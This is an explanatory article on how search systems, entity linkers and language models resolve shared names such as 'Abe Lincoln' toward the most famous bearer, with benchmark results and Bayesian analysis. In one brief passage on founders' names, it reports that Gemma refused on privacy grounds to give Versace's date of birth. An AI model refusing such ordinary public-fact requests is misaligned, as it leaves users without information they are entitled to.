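# Entity ambiguity and language models' bias toward the most popular referent

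## What makes a name ambiguous, and when is favouring the famous bearer a bias?

Entity ambiguity occurs when one name is shared by several entities, such as people, towns, companies, films or songs. For example, "Abe Lincoln" is the familiar name of the sixteenth president of the United States and also the name of a jazz trombonist from Lancaster, Pennsylvania, who lived from 1907 to 2000 and supplied music and sound effects for Woody Woodpecker cartoons. The two men are namesakes, and each is a bearer of the name. When somebody asks a question about "Abe Lincoln", the referent is the bearer they have in mind. Language models, and the search systems that supply them with documents, tend to take the most famous bearer as the referent, sometimes even when the rest of the question makes little sense for that bearer.

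Shared names are common. *A Generative Entity-Mention Model for Linking Entities with Knowledge Base* (Han and Sun, 2011) counts more than 20 Wikipedia entities that "Bulls" can refer to, including a Chicago basketball team and a Queensland cricket team. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) gives a more extreme example: "Faculty of Law" appears over 300 times in one knowledge base, once per university. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this ambiguity from variability, where one entity has several names. "Obama" is ambiguous because it can mean Barack or Michelle. "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" show variability because both names refer to the same team.

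### Questions that fit one bearer and questions that fit several

The two Lincolns come from a benchmark of questions about shared names, introduced in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021). "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" fits the trombonist, while "Which battle did Abe Lincoln fight in?" fits the president better, although he served under three months in the Illinois militia in 1832 and never saw combat. "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" fits both men, and the correct answer is Hardin County, Kentucky, for the president and Lancaster, Pennsylvania, for the trombonist.

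A question is resolvable if its wording fits only one bearer of a name, because someone who knows enough about the Lincolns, for example, can work out which one the asker means. If the wording fits several bearers, the question is underspecified, and only the asker can settle which one is meant. When a model answers an underspecified question anyway, the bearer it picks is its preferred reading. Whether it should answer or ask first is a separate problem.

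Whether a question can be resolved to one bearer depends on the list of bearers. Wikipedia also has an article on a Captain Abraham Lincoln, the president's grandfather, and if he counts as an "Abe Lincoln", the battle question may have two candidates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own questions may similarly be ambiguous because Wikidata, the database they used, lacks a fact.

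They also supplied the terms for fame. The head entity is the most popular bearer of a name, measured by Wikipedia page views, and any less popular bearer is a tail entity. So the president is the head and the trombonist is in the tail. This ranking compares only bearers of the same name. Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, call a less common bearer "overshadowed" and point out that an overshadowed entity can be quite well known. For example, Michael I. Jordan, the machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, is well known, but the basketball player with the same name is more famous.

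Different systems choose the bearer of a name at different stages. An entity-linking system matches each name in a text to an entry in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia, and it chooses among the candidate entries in an explicit step called entity disambiguation. A retriever ranks documents by their relevance to a question and passes the top ones to a model that writes the answer. The retriever never has to name a bearer, but if all the top documents are about the president, the model is unlikely to describe the trombonist. A model can also answer from parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from training without documents or search. The choice then happens inside the network and is visible only in the answer.

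### The best possible guess

Two things ought to influence a guess about the referent. One is the prior, which is how likely each bearer is to be the referent before anyone looks at the rest of the question. The other is the context, and specifically how likely those surrounding words would be if the asker meant this bearer or that one. Bayes' rule says how to combine them:

P(bearer | name, context) ∝ P(bearer | name) × P(context | bearer)

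The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". We calculate the product on the right for every bearer, then scale the results so that they add up to 1.

Han and Sun built an entity linker on this rule. They modelled a writer as picking an entity, then a name for it, then the words around the name. They estimated a probability for each step from more than 23 million Wikipedia hyperlinks, which are useful evidence because a link's visible text is a name and its target is the entity the writer meant. They estimated the popularity of the basketball player Michael Jordan at 8.21 × 10⁻⁶ and that of the Berkeley professor with the same name at 7.50 × 10⁻⁸, which makes the player about 110 times as popular.

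The prior probability that a name refers to a particular bearer depends on the name as well as the bearer's fame. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), which covers how to build knowledge bases, gives the example that "Trump" most likely means Donald Trump, while "Donald" most likely means Donald Duck, although Donald Trump remains a candidate.

Suppose ten million people ask a question about "Abe Lincoln", and 999 in every 1,000 of them mean the president. The other 10,000 people mean the trombonist.

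A question about which instrument he plays is a strong clue that the person means the trombonist. If one in 10,000 of the people who mean the president would ask it, and half of those who mean the trombonist would, then 999 people ask it about the president and 5,000 about the trombonist. The president's share is 999 out of 5,999, or about 17%, so a perfect reasoner answers "trombone".

A weaker clue gives a different result. Suppose the question touches on music in some general way, and that 1% of the president's askers would put it, against 90% of the trombonist's. That is 99,900 people against 9,000, and the president's share is about 92%. The clue favours the trombonist by a factor of 90, which would be decisive in most settings, and it still loses to a prior of 999 to 1. (At odds of 110 to 1, the ratio for the two Jordans, the same clue would leave the famous bearer at 55%, close to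 a coin toss.)

So a perfect reasoner often picks the famous bearer, and in the weak-clue case it is wrong for all 9,000 people who meant the trombonist. A wrong-referent answer, meaning one about a bearer the asker did not have in mind, is therefore not by itself evidence of bias. Favouring the common bearer is often a good policy. *Learning Entity Linking Features for Emerging Entities* (2022) reports that on many real datasets, a linker that uses only the prior and ignores the context can be right more than 80% of the time.

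It may seem odd that the president keeps 17% on a question that I counted as resolvable above is about the trombonist.

People ask questions out of idle curiosity or from mistaken premises, so somebody may well ask whether the president played an instrument. If nobody could ever ask that about him, the probability that the question refers to him would be zero, however strongly the prior favoured him.

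### Giving the prior too much weight

The bias is giving the prior more weight than it deserves. In the strong-clue case, the prior odds for the president are 999 to 1, and the clue multiplies them by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, which gives odds of about 0.2 to 1, the same 17% as before. A reasoner who overweights the prior in effect raises the prior odds to a power above 1. With an exponent of 1.5, 999 becomes about 31,600, the final odds are about 6.3 to 1, and the president is the favourite again.

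| Probability that the asker means the president | Prior at its proper weight | Prior odds to the power 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong clue (asks about his instrument) | 17% | 86% |
| Weak clue (touches on music) | 92% | 99.7% |

A test for the bias needs clues strong enough to make the biased reasoner and the ideal one disagree (bottom row), because with a weak clue they give the same answer. The distortion doesn't have to be extreme. In the strong-clue case, any exponent above about 1.23 flips the answer.

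A model can choose the wrong Lincoln because its prior is inflated or because it gives the clue too little weight. For example, if the prior odds stay at 999 to 1 but the clue's factor of 0.0002 is raised to the power 0.7, the probability that the name refers to the president comes out at 72%. In both cases the prior has too much influence on the decision, and nobody can tell from a single answer which fault produced it. The prior may also be wrong for the audience, since odds of 999 to 1 would be absurd on a forum for jazz collectors.

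Provatorova and colleagues tested which bearer a system picks by default by placing ambiguous names in sentences with no useful clue, such as one about scarcity fuelling creativity that ends with the writer being reminded of the name. The system's choice there must come from its prior. If it picks the same bearer when the sentence contains a good clue for somebody else, the context has failed to override that prior. They also checked that people could use the clues. Two annotators, choosing between a common and an uncommon bearer without seeing popularity scores, scored 0.95 on average for the common ones and 0.96 for the uncommon ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sample was small, with 37 snippets of each kind after the removal of unclear cases, but it gives no sign that fame helped the annotators.

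Psychologists use the term "conservatism" for giving too much weight to the prior relative to the evidence. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of ChatGPT for this error and for the opposite one, giving the prior too little weight. In the classic experiment it used, someone draws balls from one of two cages, and the subject, who knows the mix of colours in each cage and the chance of each cage being the source, has to say which cage it was. GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior. GPT-4 generally understood that Bayes' rule applied but made algebra mistakes, and the later o1 came close to perfect Bayesian reasoning. So a model that picks the wrong Lincoln need not be bad at combining probabilities. The cage problem supplies all the probabilities, but a model asked about Abe Lincoln has to rely on whatever estimates it absorbed in training.

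### Where a model's prior comes from

A language model learns its preference for the famous bearer of a name from its training text. It is trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, where most uses of "Abe Lincoln" refer to the president, so continuations that fit him are usually the right prediction. An entity's fame outside the training text is fairly closely related to how often it appears there. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong correlation between how often entities occur in Dolma, the open training text of the OLMo models, and their popularity on Wikipedia.

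This explains why a prior exists, but it's less clear why the prior should still affect a question that only one bearer fits. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that the prior drops out in principle when only one output is compatible with the input, but that in practice a model has only an imperfect estimate of how well each output fits. Several outputs therefore keep some probability, and the model leans towards those that are more common in general. They do not assume that the network literally calculates a prior and multiplies it by anything, only that it should behave like a system that does.

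Their tests used tasks with a single correct answer. When GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher, it succeeded 51% of the time if the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 is an old model, and decoding a cipher is very different from working out who a shared name refers to. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) later tested o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It was more accurate overall, but still did better on likely outputs than on unlikely ones.

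*The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) locates a similar exponent inside language models, although it applies to words and not to bearers. The paper examines a model's last step, which turns its internal state into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Liu and colleagues found a single direction in that state that encodes how common each token is in general. How far the state points along this direction acts as an exponent on token frequency, like the 1.5 above. The exponent is high when the context is vague and falls as the context becomes informative. It is lower in larger models, and lower still in most versions with extra training in reasoning or mathematics.

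Liu and colleagues also turned the exponent down by hand. In one arithmetic problem, a small Llama model left the host of a party out of its count because, after "There are 4 friends", it ranked a plain comma above the word "invited", which would have led it to the right answer. With the exponent at 65% of its normal value, "invited" ranked above the comma. Across 1,536 such problems, the change removed about 14% of the model's errors, but only two of the nine models tested showed a statistically significant gain. A preference for common tokens differs from a preference for famous people, but the general picture carries over to names, in that a prior's weight varies with the context and can be set too high.

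### Errors that look alike

A model can fail on "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" in several ways. It may choose the wrong bearer of the name and explain that the president was not known as a musician. It may choose the right bearer but lack the fact, correctly describing a jazz player of the 1930s but saying he played the cornet, which was his father's instrument. Or it may blend the two men and describe a trombonist born in Kentucky who became president. The bias towards famous bearers concerns the first kind of failure, where every detail of the answer can be true of the person it describes.

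The distinction is easily lost because "popularity bias" covers much more than names. For instance, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and found that they tend to pick well-known wrong options over less-known right ones. Those options have different names, so it is clear what each one refers to. Poor recall of obscure facts is a separate problem. One way to distinguish it from a wrong choice of bearer is to ask for the same fact twice, once with the bare name and once with a description that fits only one bearer, such as "the jazz musician Abe Lincoln, born in 1907". A model that answers correctly only with the description can recall the fact but chooses the wrong bearer when given the bare name.

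## How was the bias first measured in search and entity-linking systems?

Ordinary test sets don't reveal a system's preference for the most famous bearer of a name. Researchers usually build them by sampling news articles or tweets, where most names refer to the best-known bearer, so a system that always picks that bearer scores well. Measuring the bias requires text about less famous bearers, which is hard to find in quantity. KORE50, a 2012 test that combined ambiguous names with obscure entities, had just 50 handwritten sentences. In 2021, two groups found ways to produce thousands of examples. Chen and colleagues used theirs to test retrievers, and Provatorova and colleagues used theirs to test entity linkers.

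### Questions about every bearer of a name

Suppose a retriever returns the president's article for "Which battle did Abe Lincoln fight in?" That is weak evidence that it can tell the Lincolns apart, because a retriever that returned the president for every question containing the name would do just as well. Chen and colleagues therefore grouped their questions into AmbER sets (short for Ambiguous Entity Retrieval). Each set meets three criteria:

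- All its questions are about entities with the same name.
- It covers the head entity and at least one tail entity.
- Every question is resolvable.

A retriever handles the name "Abe Lincoln" correctly only if it finds the president when asked about a battle and the trombonist when asked about an instrument.

Chen and colleagues generated the sets automatically from Wikidata, in five steps:

1. Wikidata lists several names, or aliases, for many entities. They collected the aliases that more than one entity shares, and kept only certain types of entity, such as people, films, albums and businesses.
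2. They ranked the bearers of each alias by Wikipedia page views in October 2019, which decided the head and the tail. If the head led the most popular tail entity by less than 10%, they dropped the set, because monthly page views are noisy.
3. They looked up a short list of properties for each bearer, such as a person's instrument, sport or military branch, or a film's screenwriter. They deleted any property that two bearers in the set both had. If Wikidata had listed an instrument for the president as well, the trombone question would have gone.
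4. They kept a fact only if it appeared in roughly the first page of the bearer's Wikipedia article (350 tokens). This removed about two-thirds of the facts about people.
5. They inserted the name into templates such as "What musical instrument does ___ play?", with about three templates for each property.

Chen and colleagues turned each surviving fact into four queries: a question, a name paired with a property, and two claims to check, one true and one false. The name and property were for slot filling, a task in which a system supplies the missing value. For the false claims, they used the most common wrong value in Wikidata, so the false claim about the trombonist was "Abe Lincoln played the piano."

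The collection has 2,093 sets about people and 5,237 about other things, with about 80,000 queries in all. For example, one set includes the artist Yoko Ono and a judoka of the same name, and another includes Apple the company, a band and a 1980 film.

Automatic generation also let in some odd questions, because any alias counts, however rarely people use it. For example, Wikidata lists "The Big Cactus" as an alias of the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, so the method can produce questions like "What sport did The Big Cactus play?"

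### How four retrievers did

The test covered four retrievers, which all searched the same snapshot of Wikipedia. TF-IDF scores an article by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to words that few articles contain. DPR uses a neural network to turn queries and passages into lists of numbers, then ranks passages by how close their numbers are to the query's. BLINK, an entity linker, matches the query to Wikipedia entities and ranks their articles by how well the entities match. Bootleg is another entity linker, designed to handle rare entities.

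The table gives the results for questions about people. The first two columns of figures show how often the right article came top.

| Retriever | Right article first (head) | Right article first (tail) | Sets with every question right | Namesake ranked above right article (head) | Namesake ranked above right article (tail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2% | 7.3% | 0.1% | 27.9% | 76.1% |
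| DPR | 19.6% | 7.9% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% | 6.6% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 36.1% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

All four systems were more accurate on the famous bearers of a name than on the less famous ones. TF-IDF was nearly four times as accurate on the famous bearers, and even Bootleg, the best of the four, was 1.3 times as accurate. Bootleg got every question right in only about a third of the sets, and TF-IDF did so in about two of the 2,093 sets.

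The retrievers scored higher on the head entities in all 24 comparisons, which covered four retrievers, three tasks and two collections. The absolute scores varied widely with the form of the query. Bootleg put the right article first for 67% of the questions about people, but for only 35% of the claims generated from the same facts. I would therefore put more weight on the gaps than on the absolute scores.

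The result for TF-IDF is surprising because TF-IDF only counts words and has no training from which it could have learned a prior. Chen and colleagues suggest that famous entities have longer Wikipedia articles, which could raise their word counts. If so, a search system can favour the famous bearer of a name without representing fame, because more has been written about that person.

### Entity confusion and the popularity gap

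When a retriever misses the trombonist's article, the article it ranks first might be about the president, but it might also be about trombones or the city of Lincoln, Nebraska. To separate these failures, Chen and colleagues also measured entity confusion, the percentage of queries where the retriever ranks an article about another entity with the same name above the right one. The last two columns of the table show entity confusion.

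Confusion was about three times as common on tail questions as on head questions for TF-IDF, eight times for Bootleg and ten times for DPR. Each entity in a set has the same number of namesakes, so the two rates should have been about equal if fame made no difference.

Namesakes were involved in a much larger share of Bootleg's failures than of DPR's. Bootleg failed on 40.9% of tail questions. A namesake ranked above the right article on 28.7% of all tail questions, or about 70% of Bootleg's failures. For DPR the share was only about 29%, so most of its failures had other causes. Low accuracy on tail entities is therefore not a direct measure of the bias, and a study that reports only accuracy can overstate it.

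Chen and colleagues then checked whether a bigger difference in fame went with a bigger difference in accuracy. They defined the popularity gap between a head entity with *p*ₕ page views and a tail entity with *p*ₜ page views as:

popularity gap = (*p*ₕ − *p*ₜ) / *p*ₜ

The popularity gap is the difference in views between the head and tail entities, divided by the tail's views. If the tail has 1,000 views, a head with 1,500 gives a gap of 50%, and a head with 3,000 gives a gap of 200%. The researchers sorted head-tail pairs into bins by this gap and, for each bin, subtracted the retriever's accuracy on tail questions from its accuracy on head questions. The difference in accuracy tended to grow with the popularity gap.

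However, the top bin held every pair with a gap above 100%, so a bearer with slightly more than twice a namesake's views was grouped with one that had a thousand times as many. The analysis therefore shows that the bias grows with the gap in views until one bearer has about double the other's views, but not what happens beyond that. The relationship is also a correlation, and fame is associated with other things, such as article length.

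### Was the search at fault?

To check whether the template questions were too vague to answer, Chen and colleagues gave seven participants about 120 of them, each with three articles about entities from the same set, and asked them to pick the relevant article. The participants chose correctly for 100% of the questions about people and 97.9% of those about other entities, so the questions contained enough information to identify the right article. The retrievers did worse on the same choice among three articles about people. TF-IDF scored 43% and Bootleg 80%, where guessing would score 33%.

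The reader, the model that extracts an answer from the retrieved articles, could also have been at fault if it did worse on obscure subjects. To test this, Chen and colleagues skipped the search and gave the reader the right article.

The gap between head and tail entities mostly disappeared when the reader was given the right article. On questions about non-human entities, it scored 85.1 for the head and 81.8 for the tail, on a 0-to-100 scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. When it checked claims about people, it was right more often for tail entities (80.3%) than for head entities (73.6%). With 20 retrieved articles in place of the right one, its scores on the non-human questions fell to 31.3 for the head and 20.4 for the tail. Chen and colleagues conclude that the bias came from the retrievers rather than the readers.

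That is probably mostly right, but the control gave the reader a single article, about the right person, so it didn't test whether the reader could choose between people with the same name. Some other results suggest that it would have had trouble doing so. On questions about people, BLINK's top 20 articles included the right one almost as often for tail entities (57.5%) as for head entities (60.3%). Yet the reader working from those articles scored 22.3 on tail entities and 33.8 on head entities.

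Failure to find the right article can't explain a difference that large. The reader may have taken answers from the wrong person's article. Or questions about the famous bearers may have been easier because several articles mention the same fact, so the reader could find the answer even without the main article. Chen and colleagues' results don't show which explanation is right.

### Overshadowed names

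Entity linkers usually work on names in running text, not on questions. Provatorova and colleagues built the ShadowLink benchmark to test them on overshadowed entities, which share a name with a more common entity. They estimated how common an entity is by counting the Wikipedia pages that link to its article.

The researchers began with Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles a reader might want under one name. For each entity, they followed the references in its article to web pages outside Wikipedia and searched those pages for the entity's full name. They then extracted a sentence or so around the name and replaced the name with the ambiguous version from the disambiguation page. For example, a sentence about Paul Smith became a sentence about "Smith", with the right answer known in advance. They avoided Wikipedia's own text because many entity linkers had been trained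 on it.

This produced about 16,000 snippets for 904 ambiguous names, including the uninformative sentences that Provatorova and colleagues used to find each system's default choice.

ShadowLink's replacement step makes the test harder than ordinary reading because it removes the first name that the original page gave. In a sample of 91 snippets, 14 were too ambiguous for at least one of two annotators to decide. A perfect linker would presumably lose some points on those, but far fewer than the tested linkers lost.

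The benchmark also has a control group of rare entities whose names are mostly unambiguous. The table shows the scores of eight linkers and the year each came out. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a system's links that were correct with the share of all correct links that it found.

| Linker | Overshadowed bearer | Most common bearer | Rare entity, mostly unambiguous name |
|---|---|---|---|
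| TagMe 2 (2010) | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| AIDA (2011) | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| DBpedia Spotlight (2011) | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| AGDISTIS/MAG (2014) | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| FOX (2014) | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| WAT (2014) | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| GENRE (2020) | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| REL (2020) | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

Every linker scored lowest on the overshadowed bearers. The best score on these was 0.35, whereas the human annotators were almost perfect on the clear snippets. The linkers' scores on the common bearers were also unimpressive, partly because the linkers could pick any entity in the knowledge base, while the annotators chose between two.

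The last column is the most informative one. REL scored 0.91 on rare entities and 0.21 on overshadowed ones, many of which are better known. So obscurity on its own was not much of an obstacle. A linker that could find an obscure village with a distinctive name could still miss Michael Jordan the researcher. (DBpedia Spotlight's 0.19 looks like an exception, but it made very few links to rare entities, and 97% of those it made were right.)

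### Did the linkers ignore the context?

A linker could score low on overshadowed entities because it relies too heavily on its prior or because it is generally inaccurate. To separate the two, Provatorova and colleagues compared each answer from the four best systems with the same system's default choice for that name.

On the overshadowed snippets, REL gave a wrong answer that matched its default 51% of the time, compared with 44% for GENRE, 32% for WAT and 20% for AIDA. These answers made up about 65% of REL's wrong links, 59% of GENRE's, 67% of WAT's and 34% of AIDA's. Provatorova and colleagues say that most of the errors come from priors, which is true of three of the four systems. AIDA relied least on its defaults and also did best on overshadowed entities.

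A system's default isn't always the most famous bearer of a name, though. When the snippet was about the most common bearer and GENRE returned its default, it was wrong about two-thirds of the time, so its default must usually have been some other entity. In the same situation, WAT's default was right about three-quarters of the time. GENRE had strong defaults that the context failed to change, but they often didn't match the most common bearer by Wikipedia's link counts, so a bias towards famous entities explains only part of its trouble with names.

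Some failures also happen before the linker chooses an entity. Many linkers first draw up a shortlist of candidates, and if the right entity isn't on it, they can't choose it, however well they use context. *Focusing on Context is NICE* (2022), which presents a method for overshadowed entities, removed every ShadowLink entry whose shortlist lacked the right answer. This isolates the choice itself, but the scores no longer measure how often a complete system would fail.

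All twelve systems in the two tables date from 2020 or earlier, and none is a conversational language model. They ranked articles or picked entries from a knowledge base, whereas a chat model often answers from memory, which requires different tests. But researchers have since given language models the same entity-linking task, so it continues to provide evidence.

### Language models and old music journals

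*Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (Graciotti, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) presents MHERCL, a benchmark of 875 sentences from British music periodicals published between 1823 and 1900. Two students matched its 2,370 names to Wikidata by hand. Many of the people in it are obscure, and 30% of the names have no Wikidata entry. For those names, the correct response is "NIL".

A sentence from 1824 mentions "a quartet from Naumann". Wikipedia lists more than 30 possible Naumanns, but a reader can narrow them down to one by noticing that the sentence is about music and that the composer must have been born before 1824.

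Graciotti and colleagues counted how often each system chose an entity more popular than the right one, measuring popularity by links within Wikipedia. GENRE did this in 16% of cases and BLINK in 10%. Two language models were given the sentence and had to answer with a Wikipedia title or NIL. GPT-4o mini chose a more popular entity in 6% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 5%. The rates were higher on a separate collection of historical newspapers, at 25% for GENRE, 14% for BLINK, 8% for GPT-4o mini and 10% for Llama.

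The two language models, both from 2024, were also more accurate overall. On the music journals they scored about 0.6, against 0.53 for BLINK and 0.41 for GENRE. So the move to language models seems to have reduced the bias toward famous entities in this task.

These percentages call for caution because they mix the bias towards famous namesakes with a broader tendency to prefer well-known entities that look similar. The more popular entity need not have exactly the same name. In one sentence about Fabio Constantini, a musician who was active around 1630, BLINK chose Claudio Constantini, who was born in 1983.

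The other problem is that a system can avoid choosing a famous entity by choosing none. The language models could answer NIL, but GENRE and BLINK had to pick an entity. Graciotti and colleagues also modified BLINK to block candidates of the wrong type, such as a town where the text needs a building, and candidates dated later than the document. This reduced the rate at which one version chose a more popular entity from 11% to 8%. When they also let it answer NIL if no candidate clearly stood out, the rate fell to 3%. They credit the filters, but the option to answer NIL seems to have lowered the rate more.

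A newspaper page printed in 1790 mentions John Sullivan, an American general born in 1740. BLINK chose a John Sullivan born in 1830, and another linker, ReFinED, chose a writer born in 1946. Both language models gave the title "John Sullivan", which belongs to a Wikipedia page listing people of that name, so they avoided choosing the wrong person only because they didn't choose one at all.

Other studies of the same journals also suggest that language models still have trouble with obscure entities. *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents* (Boscariol, Bulla and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 could find the names in each sentence and link them. The larger Llama model recovered 60% of the entities, compared with 46% for ReLiK, a specialised linker. But among entities with at most 20 facts in Wikidata, even the better language models recovered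 fewer than 30%.

In one case the text mentioned the "Teatro Santo Augustino in Genoa", and both GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama linked it to the Teatro Carlo Felice, a better-known theatre in the same city. This error resembles entity ambiguity because both models linked the mention to the more famous theatre instead of the one named in the text, but it isn't entity ambiguity in the strict sense because the two theatres don't share a name.

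*KE-MHISTO* (Graciotti, Piano and colleagues, 2025) added Italian journals and broke the English results down by popularity. At the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of popularity, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 both scored zero. At the 80th percentile they scored 0.09 and 0.22, well behind the 0.49 of BELA, a specialised linker. This measure differs from the one behind the finding that language models are less drawn to popular entities, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A model that answers NIL, or gives a title that matches nothing, has missed the right entity without choosing a more famous one with the same name.

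Obscurity can't fully explain those zeros, because the same two models scored 0.60 and 0.70 at the 10th percentile on a benchmark of ordinary Wikipedia text with a similar spread of popularity. The journals also contain old-fashioned language and scanning errors, such as "Mocre" for the poet Thomas Moore, which make the context harder to use. In *It's All About the Confidence*, Santini, van Erp and Alam (2026) recovered some of the loss by having a language model choose from a linker's shortlist, reaching 0.70 on the English journals.

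## Which bearer does a language model choose when it answers from memory?

An early sign that language models are biased toward famous bearers came from tests using first names alone. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave several models a first name and checked which word each model ranked as most likely to come next. GPT2-XL, a 2019 model trained on web pages, gave "Trump" a 70.8% probability of following "Donald", although Donald was among the twenty most common men's names in the 1990 US census.

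The researchers also placed each name after a short opening. "A new report from CNN says that Donald" raised the probability of "Trump" to 99.0%, which is reasonable. "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald" lowered it to 34.1%, but "Trump" was still the most likely next word. Sometimes the opening changed which celebrity the model chose. "Marco" led to "Rubio", the American politician, after the CNN opening, and to "Polo" after an opening about a new biography. Across a list of people who were often in the news, GPT2-XL supplied the celebrity's surname for 51% of the first names when they appeared alone and for 21% after the best-friend opening.

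These figures mostly describe a prior. Many mentions of "Donald" on the web in those years referred to Donald Trump, so 70.8% may have been a fair estimate, but nobody knows the right figure for a best friend called Donald.

Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 reading-comprehension templates with slots for two people, filled the slots with first names and then swapped the names. The swap should not have affected how well a model followed the text. But when one of the names was "Hillary", it changed the answer of the model RoBERTa-large 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% for all names. So a famous bearer of a name could interfere even when the text was about somebody else. Versions of the model that had been trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about invented people, hardly showed the effect.

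### Names that are also companies

First names are an extreme case, because millions of people can share one. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to ordinary questions. They collected names shared by a company and something else, such as an animal (Jaguar), a fruit (Apple), a mythical figure (Nike), a person (Tesla), a place (Nokia, a town in Finland) or an abstract idea (Harmony). Their list has 49 entries and includes Amazon twice, for the warriors of Greek myth and for the place. The six models were Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

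They first asked each model for information about both readings of every name, such as "a company called Apple" and "a fruit Apple", and kept only the names that every model could describe in both senses. Later mistakes therefore can't come from a model lacking information about the other bearer, as they might have for the obscure people in the music journals.

Models that could describe both meanings of a name didn't always identify the name as ambiguous. Sedova and colleagues asked models a yes-or-no question about whether a name could mean anything other than, for example, a person. Only Llama 3 answered yes for every name. GPT-4o answered yes for 60% of the people's names. GPT-3.5 answered yes for 10% of the people's names and none of the mythical figures' names, although it had just described companies with all those names.

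To find each model's preferred reading, the researchers then gave it all the names of one type and asked it to group them by what they had in common. Either reading gives a sensible answer, since Jaguar, Puma and Penguin are all animals and all brands. Every model read the names of animals and fruits as animals and fruits, but the names of people and places as companies. The models differed on the names of mythical figures and abstract ideas.

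### Asking for a property

The main experiment asked for a property meant to fit one reading of a name. "Provide the founding year for Apple" refers to the company, and "Provide the color for Apple" refers to the fruit. Each question also had a version with a hint, such as "the company Apple" or "a fruit Apple". The graders checked only which bearer the answer was about, so a wrong founding year for the right company counted as correct.

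The table shows how often each model chose the right reading, in percent. The "alternative" reading is the one the model did not use when it grouped the names.

| Model | Preferred, no hint | Preferred, hint | Alternative, no hint | Alternative, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 87.8 | 95.9 | 63.3 | 69.4 |
| Mistral | 77.6 | 100.0 | 63.3 | 87.8 |
| Mixtral | 77.6 | 100.0 | 75.5 | 85.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.8 | 100.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
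| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3 | 87.8 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 100.0 |
| Average | 85.4 | 99.0 | 74.5 | 85.1 |

The paper's headline accuracy of 85% pools the questions with and without hints. People rarely add "the company" when they ask about Apple, so the average without hints, 80.0%, is the better guide to ordinary use. (The paper gives 90.5% as the average with hints, but its own rows average 92.0%.)

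Without hints, the models scored 11 points higher on their preferred readings than on the alternatives. Sedova and colleagues describe this as a clear bias across all the models, but the gap was 12 names out of 49 for Gemma and only one for Llama 3.

Hints that state which type of thing the question is about widened the gap between the readings from 11 points to 14, though they should have closed it. Part of the reason is that hints lowered the share of correct readings for the names of people from 62% to 57%. GPT-3.5 gave a date when the question was about the birth of "Versace", but when it was about "a person Versace", the model declined and responded with a question about which individual the user meant. Gemma also gave a date in the first case, but refused on privacy grounds in the second.

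GPT-3.5's answer was reasonable, because "a person Versace" could mean Gianni or Donatella. The hint specifies the type of bearer, but several people can share a surname. Some of the answers counted as failures here are therefore not choices of the wrong bearer.

### Founders and their companies

Sedova and colleagues think models prefer the reading that was more common in their training text. They used nine years of Wikipedia page views for both readings of each name as a proxy for that frequency. The founders give the clearest comparison because every question about them asks for a date of birth. The table orders them by how much more popular the company is and shows how many of the six models answered about a person.

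| Name | Company's page views for each view of the person | Models choosing the person, no hint | Models choosing the person, hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versace | 0.3 | 6 | 4 |
| Tesla | 0.6 | 5 | 5 |
| Disney | 0.7 | 6 | 3 |
| Ford | 1.0 | 5 | 3 |
| Levi Strauss | 1.6 | 6 | 6 |
| Dell | 2.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Benetton | 4.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Ferrero | 8.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Boeing | 15.8 | 0 | 2 |
| Philips | 18.0 | 1 | 2 |

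Without a hint, the models chose the person in 28 of 30 answers for the top five names and in 9 of 30 for the bottom five. Within each half, the results follow the order only loosely. For instance, the models chose the person more often for Ferrero than for Dell, even though the Ferrero company is further ahead of its founder. Levi Strauss also had an advantage because it is the only name on the list that includes a first name.

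The hint raised the count for the bottom five from 9 to 13, as a hint should for a reading that the models tend to miss. But it cut the count for the top five, where the models had already found the person, from 28 to 21.

Boeing is the clearest failure. None of the models gave William Boeing's date of birth when the question said only "Boeing". Llama 3 gave the company's founding date, and even named its founder in the same sentence. With the hint "a person Boeing", Mixtral replied that Boeing is a corporation and not a person. Yet Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 both gave a date of birth when the question was about "William E. Boeing", so for them the fact was available and the short name led to the wrong bearer. (The paper's text puts the company at nearly 1.5 times its founder's popularity, but the page views in its appendix make it about 16 times.)

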